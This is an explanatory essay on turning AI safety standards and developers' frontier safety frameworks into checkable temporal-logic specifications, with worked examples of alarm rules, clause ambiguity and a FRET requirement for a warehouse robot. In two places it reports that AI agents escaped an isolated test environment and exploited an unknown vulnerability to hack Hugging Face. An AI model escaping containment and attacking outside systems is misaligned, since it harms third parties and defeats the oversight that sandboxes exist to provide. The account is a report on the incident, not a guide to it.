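# Turning loosely worded safety standards and voluntary commitments into formal specifications

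## Safety standards, voluntary frameworks and formal specifications

A formal specification is one or more statements in a language with exact grammar and meaning, so that a person or a program can work out whether a given system or record satisfies it. Engineers have written formal specifications for software and hardware since the 1970s, but most texts that define safety for these systems are in ordinary prose, with words such as "appropriate", "effective" and "acceptable" where the wording matters most. To turn such a text into a formal specification, someone has to decide what those words require, write the decision in symbols, and check whether the result still matches what the text's writers intended.

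A safety standard is a document from a standards body or regulator that sets out what a product or process must satisfy to be considered safe. A voluntary framework is a set of safety commitments or guidance that an organisation adopts without being legally required to. Both are written in prose and can be broken down into requirements, which are single statements of what must, must not or may happen.

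### Standards, guidance and company policies

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, is a mature example. A manufacturer rates each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the driving situation arises and how well a driver could still control the car. These ratings determine an "automotive safety integrity level" from A to D, which sets how strict the design and testing must be. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) traces the idea to IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic functional safety, which has four levels and a table of measures for each.

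European Union legislation states "essential requirements" in broad terms, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write the detail. If a company follows one of these harmonised standards, authorities assume that it meets the matching legal requirement, which is known as a "presumption of conformity". The EU AI Act of 2024 works this way for high-risk systems, such as AI in medical devices or in education. It requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system and that its data have "appropriate statistical properties", but leaves both phrases to be defined in the standards. CEN and CENELEC want requirements to be "objectively verifiable". Pouget and Zuhdi illustrate the level of detail that the European Commission has in mind with its specifications for medical tests that diagnose HIV or Covid. These specify the number of experiments, whether laypeople or experts run them,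 what to measure, and the thresholds that a test must exceed, and a programmer could easily turn most of them into a script that checks compliance.

Nothing comparable was ready in time for AI. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, in Just Security, recounts that the standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline and the EU then postponed the duties for high-risk systems. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety law already covers. In the meantime, companies decide for themselves what compliance means. If an agency uses AI to screen benefit claims for fraud and no standard sets an acceptable rate of false alarms, the agency or its vendor will write down its own. The Just Security article argues that courts will later look to that document because they have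 no alternative.

The best-known voluntary guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure, manage) and names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety and privacy. It describes outcomes without prescribing how to achieve them, and nobody certifies against it, so it is hard to say what would count as failing it. The ISO/IEC 42001 standard, from the same year, does allow certification and lists 38 controls. However, it governs an organisation's management processes, as Dhiman stresses, so a certified company can still release an unsafe model.

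AI developers have also written their own frameworks. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count twelve companies that published or updated a "frontier AI safety framework" in 2025. Anthropic calls its document a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. In each framework, the developer promises to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability.

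### How a voluntary text acquires legal force

A legislature can attach legal consequences to a text it did not write, and Colorado's original 2024 AI statute did so in a limited way. According to Dhiman, it recognised the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, so a company could cite them in answer to a claim. Colorado repealed and replaced that statute in 2026.

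California went further with Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the law firm briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (Goodwin, 2025), Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, having vetoed a stricter bill the year before, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers". According to the National Law Review, these are developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Both conditions are numerical, so an engineer and an accountant could determine whether a developer meets them.

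Under section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code, the developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it defines thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies mitigations, and incorporates national and international standards. Section 22757.15 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. Violations include a developer's failure to comply with its own framework, so the state may fine a company for breaking a rule the company wrote. A promise in the framework to follow the NIST guidance would presumably bind the company too. Since a vague promise is harder to break than an exact one, the arrangement gives lawyers a reason to keep the wording loose.

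The developer can also change the text. According to Clifford Chance's *SB 53 California Sets Standards for AI Transparency* (2025), it must review the framework at least once a year, publish a justification within thirty days of any material change, and make no materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The statute does not define "material", as Zhu (2026) notes in *Silent Revision*, a study of how twelve developers have revised their frameworks. Zhu traced 710 commitments from one version to the next and compared each material change with the developer's own account of the revision. In 64% of cases the account either omitted the change or mentioned it without giving its direction or substance; in 30% it omitted the change altogether. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. A language model did the coding and Zhu was the only human adjudicator,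 so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Still, anyone who formalises a company's framework has to record which version they formalised.

In the EU, developers can choose whether to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The AI Act lets signatories rely on the Code to show that they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Zhu notes that signatories must maintain a safety and security framework and give each update to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for these models. In the United States, New York and Illinois have followed California with similar laws, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

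As of December 2026, California's most prominent action against a frontier developer does not visibly rest on SB 53. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The state considered the hack to fall below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November, asking a judge to make the company change its practices and give up the profits from them, according to the Associated Press report *California Sues OpenAI* (2026). The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes. Its introduction alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, which sounds like the breach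 that SB 53 penalises, but it uses the allegation to support a charge that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It is unclear whether a court will soon have to decide what counts as a breach of a company's own framework. Two days after the suit, California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards, according to Varona (2026) in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

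### A small rule, written as a formula

Suppose a chemical plant's safety manual contains the rule "an alarm must sound soon after overheating". Two inspectors could read the same log and disagree about whether the plant broke the rule, because it doesn't define the temperature that counts as overheating or the time within which the alarm must sound.

We can define *hot* as true whenever the temperature in the vessel is above 90 °C, *alarm* as true whenever the siren is sounding, and "soon" as within five seconds. Named conditions like *hot* and *alarm*, which are true or false of given things, are called predicates. Neither number follows from the English sentence, so someone with authority over the plant has to choose them. Computer scientists call this kind of narrowing refinement, and it has its own rules.

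The rest of the rule concerns order in time, and for that there is temporal logic, a family of logics with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Amir Pnueli, an Israeli computer scientist, brought it into the study of programs in 1977. Write G for "at every moment from now on" and F for "now or at some later moment". A first attempt at the rule is

G (hot → F alarm)

which reads: at every moment, if the vessel is hot, then the alarm sounds at that moment or later. An alarm that sounds a week later satisfies this. Worse, no log of finite length could ever prove a breach, since the alarm might always come after the log ends. A deadline on the second operator cures both faults:

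G (hot → F≤5 alarm)

Now the alarm must sound at the hot moment or within the five seconds after it. Temporal logic with time bounds of this kind is called metric temporal logic. The formula doesn't express the "must" in the English sentence, because it only describes how events unfold. Expressing duties and permissions requires an additional logic, called deontic logic.

A formula like this one is true or false of a trace, which is a record of states or events in time order. Here are two traces with the same temperatures, sampled once a second.

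| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | 85 | 88 | 91 | 93 | 94 | 95 | 92 | 89 | 87 | 86 |
| Alarm, trace A | off | off | off | off | off | on | on | on | on | off |
| Alarm, trace B | off | off | off | off | off | off | off | off | on | on |

The vessel is hot from second 2 to second 6, so there are five moments to check. In trace A, the window for second 2 runs from second 2 to second 7, and the alarm is on at second 5. The windows for seconds 3 to 6 also contain an "on", so trace A satisfies the formula. In trace B, the alarm starts at second 8, one second after the window for second 2 ends. The other four hot seconds all have an alarm in time, but G requires the condition to hold at every moment, so trace B violates the formula. If the log of trace B had stopped at second 6, the verdict would have been "undecided",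 because the alarm could still have started by second 7.

### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system or a record satisfies a specification. The exercise above verified two records. Verifying the alarm system itself is harder because the formula must hold on every trace the system could produce. Programs called model checkers do this for a mathematical model of a system by exploring every state the model can reach.

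Validation means checking that the specification expresses what its authors or users meant. Verification cannot replace it. A siren wired to sound day and night satisfies the formula on every trace, but operators would soon muffle it. The formula also accepts a siren that, once the vessel has overheated, chirps for one second every five seconds and is otherwise silent. Both are faults in the specification, and people usually find such faults by looking at a trace that the formula accepts and realizing that they would reject it. The first is easily fixed by adding a second formula that allows the alarm to sound only if the vessel was hot at some point in the previous minute. To fix the second, someone must decide how long an alarm should sound without a break, which the manual does not cover.

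A statute can be precise enough to apply and still draw the line in the wrong place. California officials applied SB 53's reporting threshold to the Hugging Face hack and found that the hack clearly did not meet it. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Pho that Newsom had made a mistake in choosing it over the earlier, broader bill. Wiener objects to where the threshold is set, and applying SB 53 more carefully would not change that.

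### Assumptions, specification and requirement

The table of traces hides one more assumption. It treats the temperature in the log as the temperature in the vessel, but the log holds only what a sensor reported. In the 1990s the software engineers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave proposed a scheme that brings such assumptions into the open. It separates three sets of statements:

- R, the requirement: what people want to be true in the world.
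- S, the specification: what the machine must do, in terms of signals that it can itself receive and send.
- K, the domain assumptions: what is true of the world whether or not anyone builds the machine.

The developer's task is to find an S such that K and S together entail R, written K, S ⊢ R. K and S must also be consistent with each other, since a contradiction entails anything.

For the plant, R is the formula from before, with *hot* now firmly about the vessel. The program cannot see the vessel. It receives a sensor reading and can switch a current to the siren. Let *high* mean that the reading is above 90 °C, and *current* that the program has switched the current on. Then the pieces might be:

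K1: G (hot → F≤2 high)

S: G (high → F≤2 current)

K2: G (current → F≤1 alarm)

K1 is the assumption that the sensor's reading passes 90 °C at most two seconds after the vessel does. K2 is the assumption that the siren sounds within a second of receiving current. Adding the delays proves R. If the vessel is hot at time t, the reading is high by t + 2, the current is on by t + 4, and the siren sounds by t + 5.

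Suppose limescale builds up on the probe until its reading lags thirty seconds behind the vessel. The vessel passes 90 °C while the reading stays at 80, and the program does nothing, as S specifies. S holds on this trace because the reading was never high, so a model checker would correctly have passed the program. R still fails, because K1 is false. The plant's log won't show the failure if it records only readings and currents. Someone has to take out the probe and look at it, so a complete translation of the manual's rule would include a duty to do this.

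Real standards depend on domain assumptions too. A manufacturer applying ISO 26262 makes an assumption about drivers when it judges that they can control a certain failure. Likewise, a developer that tests AI models in a sandbox assumes that software inside it cannot reach the outside world, and that assumption is a K. The developer could follow a rule such as "test dangerous models only inside the sandbox" in every run, and outsiders would still be at risk if the sandbox leaked. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI's agent escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and used a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers. Bonta alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before. If so, the company was relying on a K that it had reason to doubt.

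## Ways in which a requirement can be underspecified

Even when a translator has written down every domain assumption, a requirement is underspecified if, for some possible case, nobody can tell from the text whether it has been met. The chemical plant's rule about an alarm "soon after overheating" had two such gaps, and a number closed each one. But no number will help with a sentence that has two grammatical readings, so the fix depends on which fault a clause has.

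| Fault | What the text leaves open | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Which of several distinct readings applies | Choose a reading |
| Vagueness | Where the line falls among borderline cases | Set a bound |
| Open texture | How a term applies to a case nobody foresaw | Name who will decide |
| Incompleteness | What to do in a case that the text recognises but has no rule for | Add a clause |
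| Conflict | Which of two incompatible clauses prevails | Rank the clauses |
| Deferred specification | What the promised detail will be | Wait for it, with a deadline |
| Reserved discretion | Whether the organisation will act at all | Name who decides, and on what grounds |

The clauses below come from AI developers' safety frameworks, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The study is by SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. Some developers have since revised their wording.

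### Ambiguity and vagueness

xAI, which makes the Grok models, set its threshold for misuse at over a hundred deaths, or damages above $1 billion, "from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure". Suppose someone uses a model to make a nerve agent and kills 200 people at a concert. If "on critical infrastructure" describes only the cyberterrorist attacks, the threshold covers the killings. If it describes the weapons too, the threshold doesn't, because a concert hall is not critical infrastructure. With *harm* for the deaths or damages, ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the two readings are:

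harm ∧ (wmd ∨ (cyber ∧ infrastructure))

harm ∧ (wmd ∨ cyber) ∧ infrastructure

Most readers will prefer the upper formula, but the grammar permits both. The test for ambiguity is to write two formulas that a fair reader could take a sentence to mean and look for a case where they differ. The remedy is to choose one formula, preferably after asking the people who wrote the sentence.

xAI's ambiguity is syntactic, meaning that it comes from how the words group together. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (2026) lists three other kinds: lexical (a word has several meanings), semantic (a sentence has several logical forms) and pragmatic (the meaning depends on context, such as neighbouring requirements or what the reader knows of the field). Syntactic ambiguity is the easiest to search for. *Law Smells* (2021) describes a program that flags suspicious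 patterns in legal texts, such as "and" close to "or", or the phrase "and/or", and leaves a human expert to judge each one. Sometimes a drafter wants several readings to count. In that case, *When logic lays down the law* (2018) recommends writing out each reading and joining them with an explicit "or".

Faults of this kind are common. In *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements* (2014), Massey, Rutledge and colleagues gave participants 50 minutes with 104 lines of legal text. Participants found 33 ambiguities each on average, about one every three lines. However, they were looking for faults, and they used a broad list that counted vagueness and incompleteness as types of ambiguity.

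A clause with only one reading can still be vague if it has borderline cases. Many developers promise to act if a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone building a weapon, meaning that the person can do meaningfully more with the model than without it. The phrase is easy to understand, but it is vague. A drafter can test for this by ordering cases, such as a model that saves a competent chemist an hour, a week or a year, and checking whether readers who agree on all the facts still hesitate somewhere in the middle.

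The remedy for a vague term is to set a bound, as OpenAI partly did in its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is a "generational model improvement", such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained "for several months". This sets a bound on the speed but leaves the number of months vague.

*AGB-DE* (2024), a collection of clauses from German consumer contracts, suggests how much disagreement vague terms can cause. Legal experts assessed whether clauses were likely to be void and at first agreed in 76% of cases. All of their disagreements were about the meaning of a law or court ruling rather than the contract, and many involved laws with vague terms. The experts then agreed on interpretations and added them to their guidelines. This made their assessments more consistent, but a court could still read the same laws differently.

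### Open texture and incompleteness

Even a precise number of months wouldn't define a "generational" improvement. OpenAI's example makes the meaning clear enough while companies release numbered models. But if a developer updated a single model every night, there would be no generations to compare, and two people who knew every fact about the model could reasonably disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

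Philosophers use the term "open texture" for the possibility that an unforeseen case will leave even a well-defined term without a settled application. The idea comes from Friedrich Waismann, who, as Thornton recounts in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argued that language necessarily has this property. Because nobody can list unforeseen cases, a drafter has to test for open texture indirectly, by taking a term whose known borderline cases are settled, changing a background fact that its definition relied on, and checking whether it is still clear how the term applies. A drafter can't remove open texture in advance, but can name the person who will rule on new cases and require that person to add each ruling to the text.

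Incompleteness is easier to find because the text mentions the case it has no rule for. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, defines four levels of dangerous capability and describes detailed deployment safeguards for levels 1 to 3, but not for level 4. Similarly, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy states what deployment safeguards must achieve at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) but not at ASL-4. A translator can find such gaps by listing every case that the text's terms distinguish and checking whether each has a rule, and somebody must then write any rule that is missing.

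### Conflict

Anthropic introduced this policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. The policy also covers the case where another developer reaches a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasons that its own model would then add little to the overall risk, so the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards".

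Suppose this happens, Anthropic lowers its safeguards, and the risk from its model rises above the acceptable level. The commitment forbids deploying the model, but the exception appears to permit it. Anthropic could still comply with both clauses by not lowering its safeguards, so the conflict is milder than one between two duties that can't both be met. But if Anthropic deployed the model with lower safeguards, an outsider couldn't tell whether it had broken its policy.

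One can test whether two clauses conflict by writing both as formulas and looking for a course of events in which one is satisfied and the other violated, or in which the developer cannot satisfy both. Programs that generate scenarios can help, since many conflicts appear only in unusual combinations of circumstances. Stating which clause prevails resolves the conflict. In this case, Anthropic also promised that if it used the exception, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate, which suggests that it meant the exception to prevail.

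### Deferred specification and reserved discretion

Developers often promise to work out the details later. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" to models that reach its highest level of misalignment risk. Anthropic committed to developing "an affirmative case" that its models are safe, without a plan for getting there. As a formula, such a promise is just

F developed

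which has the same fault as the first attempt at the alarm rule: no finite record can prove a breach. To identify a deferral, ask what the developer must have done by today. If the answer is "nothing yet", then the detail will have to wait, but a translator can propose a deadline in the meantime:

G (crossed → specified)

Here *crossed* means that some model has reached the capability level, and *specified* means that the developer has published the safeguards for that level. An outsider could check whether the developer has published the safeguards even before anyone knew what they would be.

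A clause that reserves discretion can look like a commitment while excluding nothing. xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". If the risks meet that description and xAI does nothing, it has still kept its word, because "may" allows it to act or not. Every trace therefore satisfies the clause. Phrases such as "as appropriate" or "if deemed necessary" have the same effect when the developer judges what is appropriate or necessary.

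If a requirement names who decides, on what grounds, and where they must record the decision, an auditor can check that the right person decided and gave reasons, though not that the decision was wise. Anthropic assigned the final decision on safeguards to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, whereas OpenAI assigned final decisions to "Leadership".

*Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* (2024) describes two approaches to translating clauses that leave room for discretion. Lawyers can reword the rule to reduce the discretion, as one project did when it amended the word "business" in a professional conduct rule from Singapore. Or programmers can use a language that represents the discretion explicitly, as the s(LAW) system does. Rewording makes the rule more precise but may depart from what the drafters wanted, particularly if they left the discretion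 in on purpose.

### Why drafters leave gaps

Requirements can be underspecified by accident or on purpose. *The Legislative Recipe* (2021) observes that uncertainty in a law's syntax is often inadvertent, while uncertainty about what its terms mean is often deliberate. According to *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025), legislators often use words like "reasonable" and "unconscionable" to give courts discretion over individual cases. The German laws that divided the AGB-DE experts contain vague terms so that the laws remain usable as circumstances change. A company that could be fined for breaking its own framework also has a self-interested reason to word it vaguely.

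In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known defence of deliberate gaps in rules. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars and buses, but it doesn't settle whether bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car are allowed.

Hart thought that lawmakers would face such questions even with a perfect command of language, because they can't foresee every combination of facts and their aims are not fully settled. Whoever wrote the park rule had decided that quiet mattered more than letting cars in, but had never considered whether it mattered more than the pleasure of children with toy cars. When a case about a toy car comes up, someone has to decide, and that decision makes the rule's aim more definite. Hart objected to defining "vehicle" so rigidly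 that every case has an answer, because this settles issues "in advance, but also in the dark".

Hart described two ways to handle a field where cases vary too much for a fixed rule. A legislature can demand something broad, such as "safe systems of work", and have an expert body define it for each industry, with no penalties until it has done so. Alternatively, the law can require "reasonable care" and let courts decide afterwards whether someone took it, though people may then learn what the law required only after they have broken it. Hart still thought fixed rules work well where one feature of an act nearly always outweighs the rest, as with killing, or where people mainly need to do the same thing, as with driving on one side of the road.

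The American legal scholar Lon Fuller thought that Hart had conceded too little. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), his reply to the lecture in which Hart used the park example, he imagined a working truck from the Second World War mounted in the park as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule was meant to keep it out. According to Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Fuller took this to show that the language of a rule can never determine an outcome by itself. His conclusion is stronger than one example can support, since a person can apply a speed limit on most days without thinking about its purpose. But the truck shows why defining a predicate more precisely is not enough. A formula with a perfect definition of *vehicle* would still ban the memorial, and only validation would reveal the mistake.

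### The cost of writing a rule too early

*Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between two kinds of legal command as a matter of cost. A rule, such as a speed limit, has its content before anyone acts, whereas a "standard", such as "drive at a reasonable speed", gets its content afterwards, when a court applies it. We can call the second kind a broad command to avoid confusion with safety standards such as ISO 26262. Rules usually cost more to write because someone must research the right answer in advance. Broad commands cost more to use because each person must predict how a court will decide and each court must work out the answer again.

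A simplified version of the comparison shows why frequency matters. Let a rule cost W to write and a to apply each time, and let a broad command cost w to write and A to apply, where W is larger than w and A is larger than a. Over n cases, the rule is cheaper if W + an is less than w + An, which is to say if

n > (W − w) / (A − a)

Suppose that a rule costs $1,000,000 to write and $1,000 per case to apply, while a broad command costs $100,000 to write and $10,000 per case. The rule is cheaper overall after 100 cases. Speed limits easily exceed that number because millions of people drive, but a situation that arises twice a decade would not justify the expense of a rule. Kaplow also considered the effect on behaviour, since people are more likely to follow a law if they can cheaply find out what it requires.

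How precise a requirement is and when its content is decided are separate matters, as Kaplow (2012) stressed in *General Characteristics of Rules*. A rule written in advance can be crude, while a court deciding afterward can draw very fine distinctions. So a developer that isn't ready to commit to a number could still commit to having an outside body set a precise one later.

There is a strong case for leaving gaps in frontier AI frameworks. Only a handful of companies train such models, and the models differ, so there are few comparable cases. The science is also unsettled, and there is no agreed method for turning test results into a probability of catastrophe. Uses vary too. A limit on answers about poisons that suits an anonymous teenager would keep a hospital toxicologist from getting the information they need.

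The wrong rule can also be worse than none. Suppose a framework required that fewer than 1% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) succeed. The result would depend on which jailbreaks the developer tried, and a developer that tried only last year's would pass. A vague duty to withstand realistic attackers would at least give a critic grounds to object. A bound could instead be too strict, holding back a harmless model and taking safety staff away from more serious problems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

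This argument justifies some gaps better than others. Uncertainty about the science is a good reason to defer a safeguard or leave a bound open for now, but not to publish an ambiguous sentence or conflicting clauses. Hart's solutions also depend on a court or public body to fill the gap, whereas a voluntary framework usually leaves that to the developer, which has a commercial interest in the answer. Waiting for a court to define reasonable care makes sense for road accidents, because courts can learn from each case, but it makes much less sense for a harm that may be irreversible.

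Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* that when software applies an underspecified law, whoever writes the code has to choose a reading, so the same law may be applied unevenly. A programmer would then be exercising discretion that the legislature had meant for a judge.

### An assessment of twelve developers' frameworks

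To determine what the frameworks commit developers to, Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies that had published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings.

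Each company received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, 780 scores in all. A score of 10% means that the framework barely mentions the practice, 50% that it covers the practice moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% that it leaves little room for improvement. Firm promises ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). One researcher scored three of the headings and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed everything for consistency.

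Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best-scoring practices for every criterion would score 54%, which is the study's "peer ceiling".

| Heading | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

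The peer ceiling weakens the excuse that nobody knows how to do better, but more under some headings than others. Board committees and internal audits are long established in banking and aviation, and most AI developers could adopt them now. For risk analysis, Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the low ceiling may mean the methods don't exist yet. Developers tend to be specific where established practice is available. Amazon, for example, names the encryption standards that protect its models.

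Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. A complete definition would combine a probability with a severity, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. OpenAI came closer than most, because it counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic cost runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. However, it didn't state what probability of such harm it would accept, so a reader can't tell whether its safeguards are strict enough by its own standard.

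These percentages don't measure underspecification alone. A company with no risk officer loses points for lacking one, however clearly it writes. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding, and the researchers expected low scores from such a young field. They checked whether a framework describes a practice, not whether the practice is good, so a precise threshold could score well even if it were far too high to catch a dangerous model. They acknowledge that reasonable people might score some passages differently, and they published their reasons for each score so that others can check them. They disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

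Stelling and colleagues' most serious caveat is that a company's framework may not reflect its practice. The company might take more precautions than it publishes, or fewer. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model's testing. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks currently work better as tools for companies' own learning than as commitments outsiders could hold them to. Even so, a court may one day have to interpret "meaningful uplift" under California's SB 53.

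## From a written clause to a checkable formula

Suppose a warehouse's safety manual contains the clause "In areas shared with people, the robot must stop promptly if somebody comes too close, and must record the event". A translator can spot the vague words, and the warehouse's managers can decide what those words should mean. Turning the clause into a formula takes several more steps, and mistakes are possible at each one.

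Cimatti, Roveri and colleagues (2010), in *Formalization and Validation of Safety-Critical Requirements*, divide the work into three phases: informal analysis of the text, formalisation and validation. They developed the method for the European Train Control System, a set of specifications that lets trains cross borders without interruption. If we add the practice of later studies, there are eight steps:

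1. Split the text into single requirements. The clause contains two, one about stopping and one about recording.
2. Classify each requirement and note which ones depend on others. Stopping is behaviour that a log can show. A manual will also contain definitions, assumptions about the building, and sentences such as "staff must act responsibly" that need a human judge.
3. Fix a glossary of predicates, so that "too close" means the same thing wherever the manual uses it.
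4. Rewrite each requirement in structured English, which has a fixed slot for each part of the sentence.
5. Supply missing times and bounds by asking someone with the authority to choose them.
6. Translate the structured English into logic.
7. Validate the result.
8. Keep a link from each formula back to its source sentence, along with the reason for each choice.

In practice, people repeat these steps. In *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2021) discuss a requirement, formalise it, and discuss it again until it is detailed enough. They also return to the requirements if a design fails a check, since the fault may lie in the requirement. The link from step 8 then shows which sentence to reconsider.

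### FRET and its sentence form

The Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, or FRET, is open-source software developed at NASA's Ames Research Center. A user types a requirement in a restricted English called FRETISH, and FRET translates it into temporal logic. Every FRETISH sentence has the same fields in the same order: scope, condition, component, "shall", timing, response. Only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory. Here is the stopping requirement, field by field:

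| Field | What it fixes | In the manual | In FRETISH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | When the requirement is in force | "In areas shared with people" | in shared mode |
| Condition | What triggers the response | "if somebody comes too close" | upon near |
| Component | Who or what must respond | "the robot" | Robot |
| Shall | That this is a requirement | "must" | shall |
| Timing | When the response must come | "promptly" | within 2 seconds |
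| Response | What must then be true | "stop" | satisfy stopped |

The glossary defines the predicates. Let *shared* be true while the robot is on a part of the floor that its map marks as open to staff, *near* while the closest person is less than 1.5 metres away, and *stopped* while the robot's speed is zero. The whole sentence is then:

in shared mode upon near Robot shall within 2 seconds satisfy stopped

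FRET builds the formula from the fields. The timing and response give F≤2 stopped (stationary now or within two seconds). "Upon" refers to the moment at which a condition becomes true. With ¬ for "not" and X for "at the next moment", the condition turns this into:

G ((¬near ∧ X near) → X F≤2 stopped) ∧ (near → F≤2 stopped)

The part before the middle ∧ covers a person who comes near while the robot is running, and the part after it covers a person who is already near when the log begins. FRET then adds the scope by finding when shared mode starts and ends and applying the formula only between those points. If the robot is in shared mode for the whole log, the formula above is enough.

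FRET offers eight scopes and ten timings. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) added an optional probability field between "shall" and the timing. The field types can now be combined in 560 ways, each with its own template. To test the translations, Mavridou and colleagues generated small random models for every template. They compared a model checker's result for the formula with the result from a separate program that works directly from the meaning of the fields. This kind of test can detect errors in FRET's translation of a sentence, but not errors in what the user typed.

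### One log, three timings

Here is a log from the robot, sampled once a second, with shared mode on throughout.

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest person (m) | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Speed (m/s) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

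Somebody comes within 1.5 metres at second 2 and again at second 9. The robot is stationary only at seconds 4 and 12. The verdict depends on which timing the translator chose for "promptly":

| Timing | Formula for the response | Person near at second 2 | Person near at second 9 | Whole log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| immediately | stopped | Fails | Fails | Violated |
| within 2 seconds | F≤2 stopped | Passes | Fails | Violated |
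| eventually | F stopped | Passes | Passes | Satisfied |

A user who leaves the timing field blank gets "eventually", the most lenient of the three options. "Immediately" may be stricter than anyone intended, because it requires the robot to be stationary already at the first sample in which the person is near, and no machine can stop from full speed that quickly.

Using "whenever" instead of "upon" applies the requirement at each moment when the condition is true, so the formula becomes G (near → F≤2 stopped). In the earlier encounter, the robot has set off again at second 5 with a person 0.8 metres away, and it doesn't stop in the next two seconds. The encounter therefore fails the "whenever" version, although it passes the "upon" version.

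Once a requirement is written as a formula, a program can check it while the machine runs. In *Monitoring ROS2*, Perez, Mavridou and colleagues (2022) use the example of a quadcopter in high wind. If a motor draws too much current for 10 seconds while the wind is strong, the current must return to an allowed level within 10 seconds. FRET translates this sentence into a formula, and two other tools turn the formula into C code that reads the aircraft's data and reports each violation. The phrase "for 10 seconds" also needed a definition. In FRET, a condition has persisted for 10 time steps once it has held at 11 consecutive time points, because the count includes both ends.

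### Refinement

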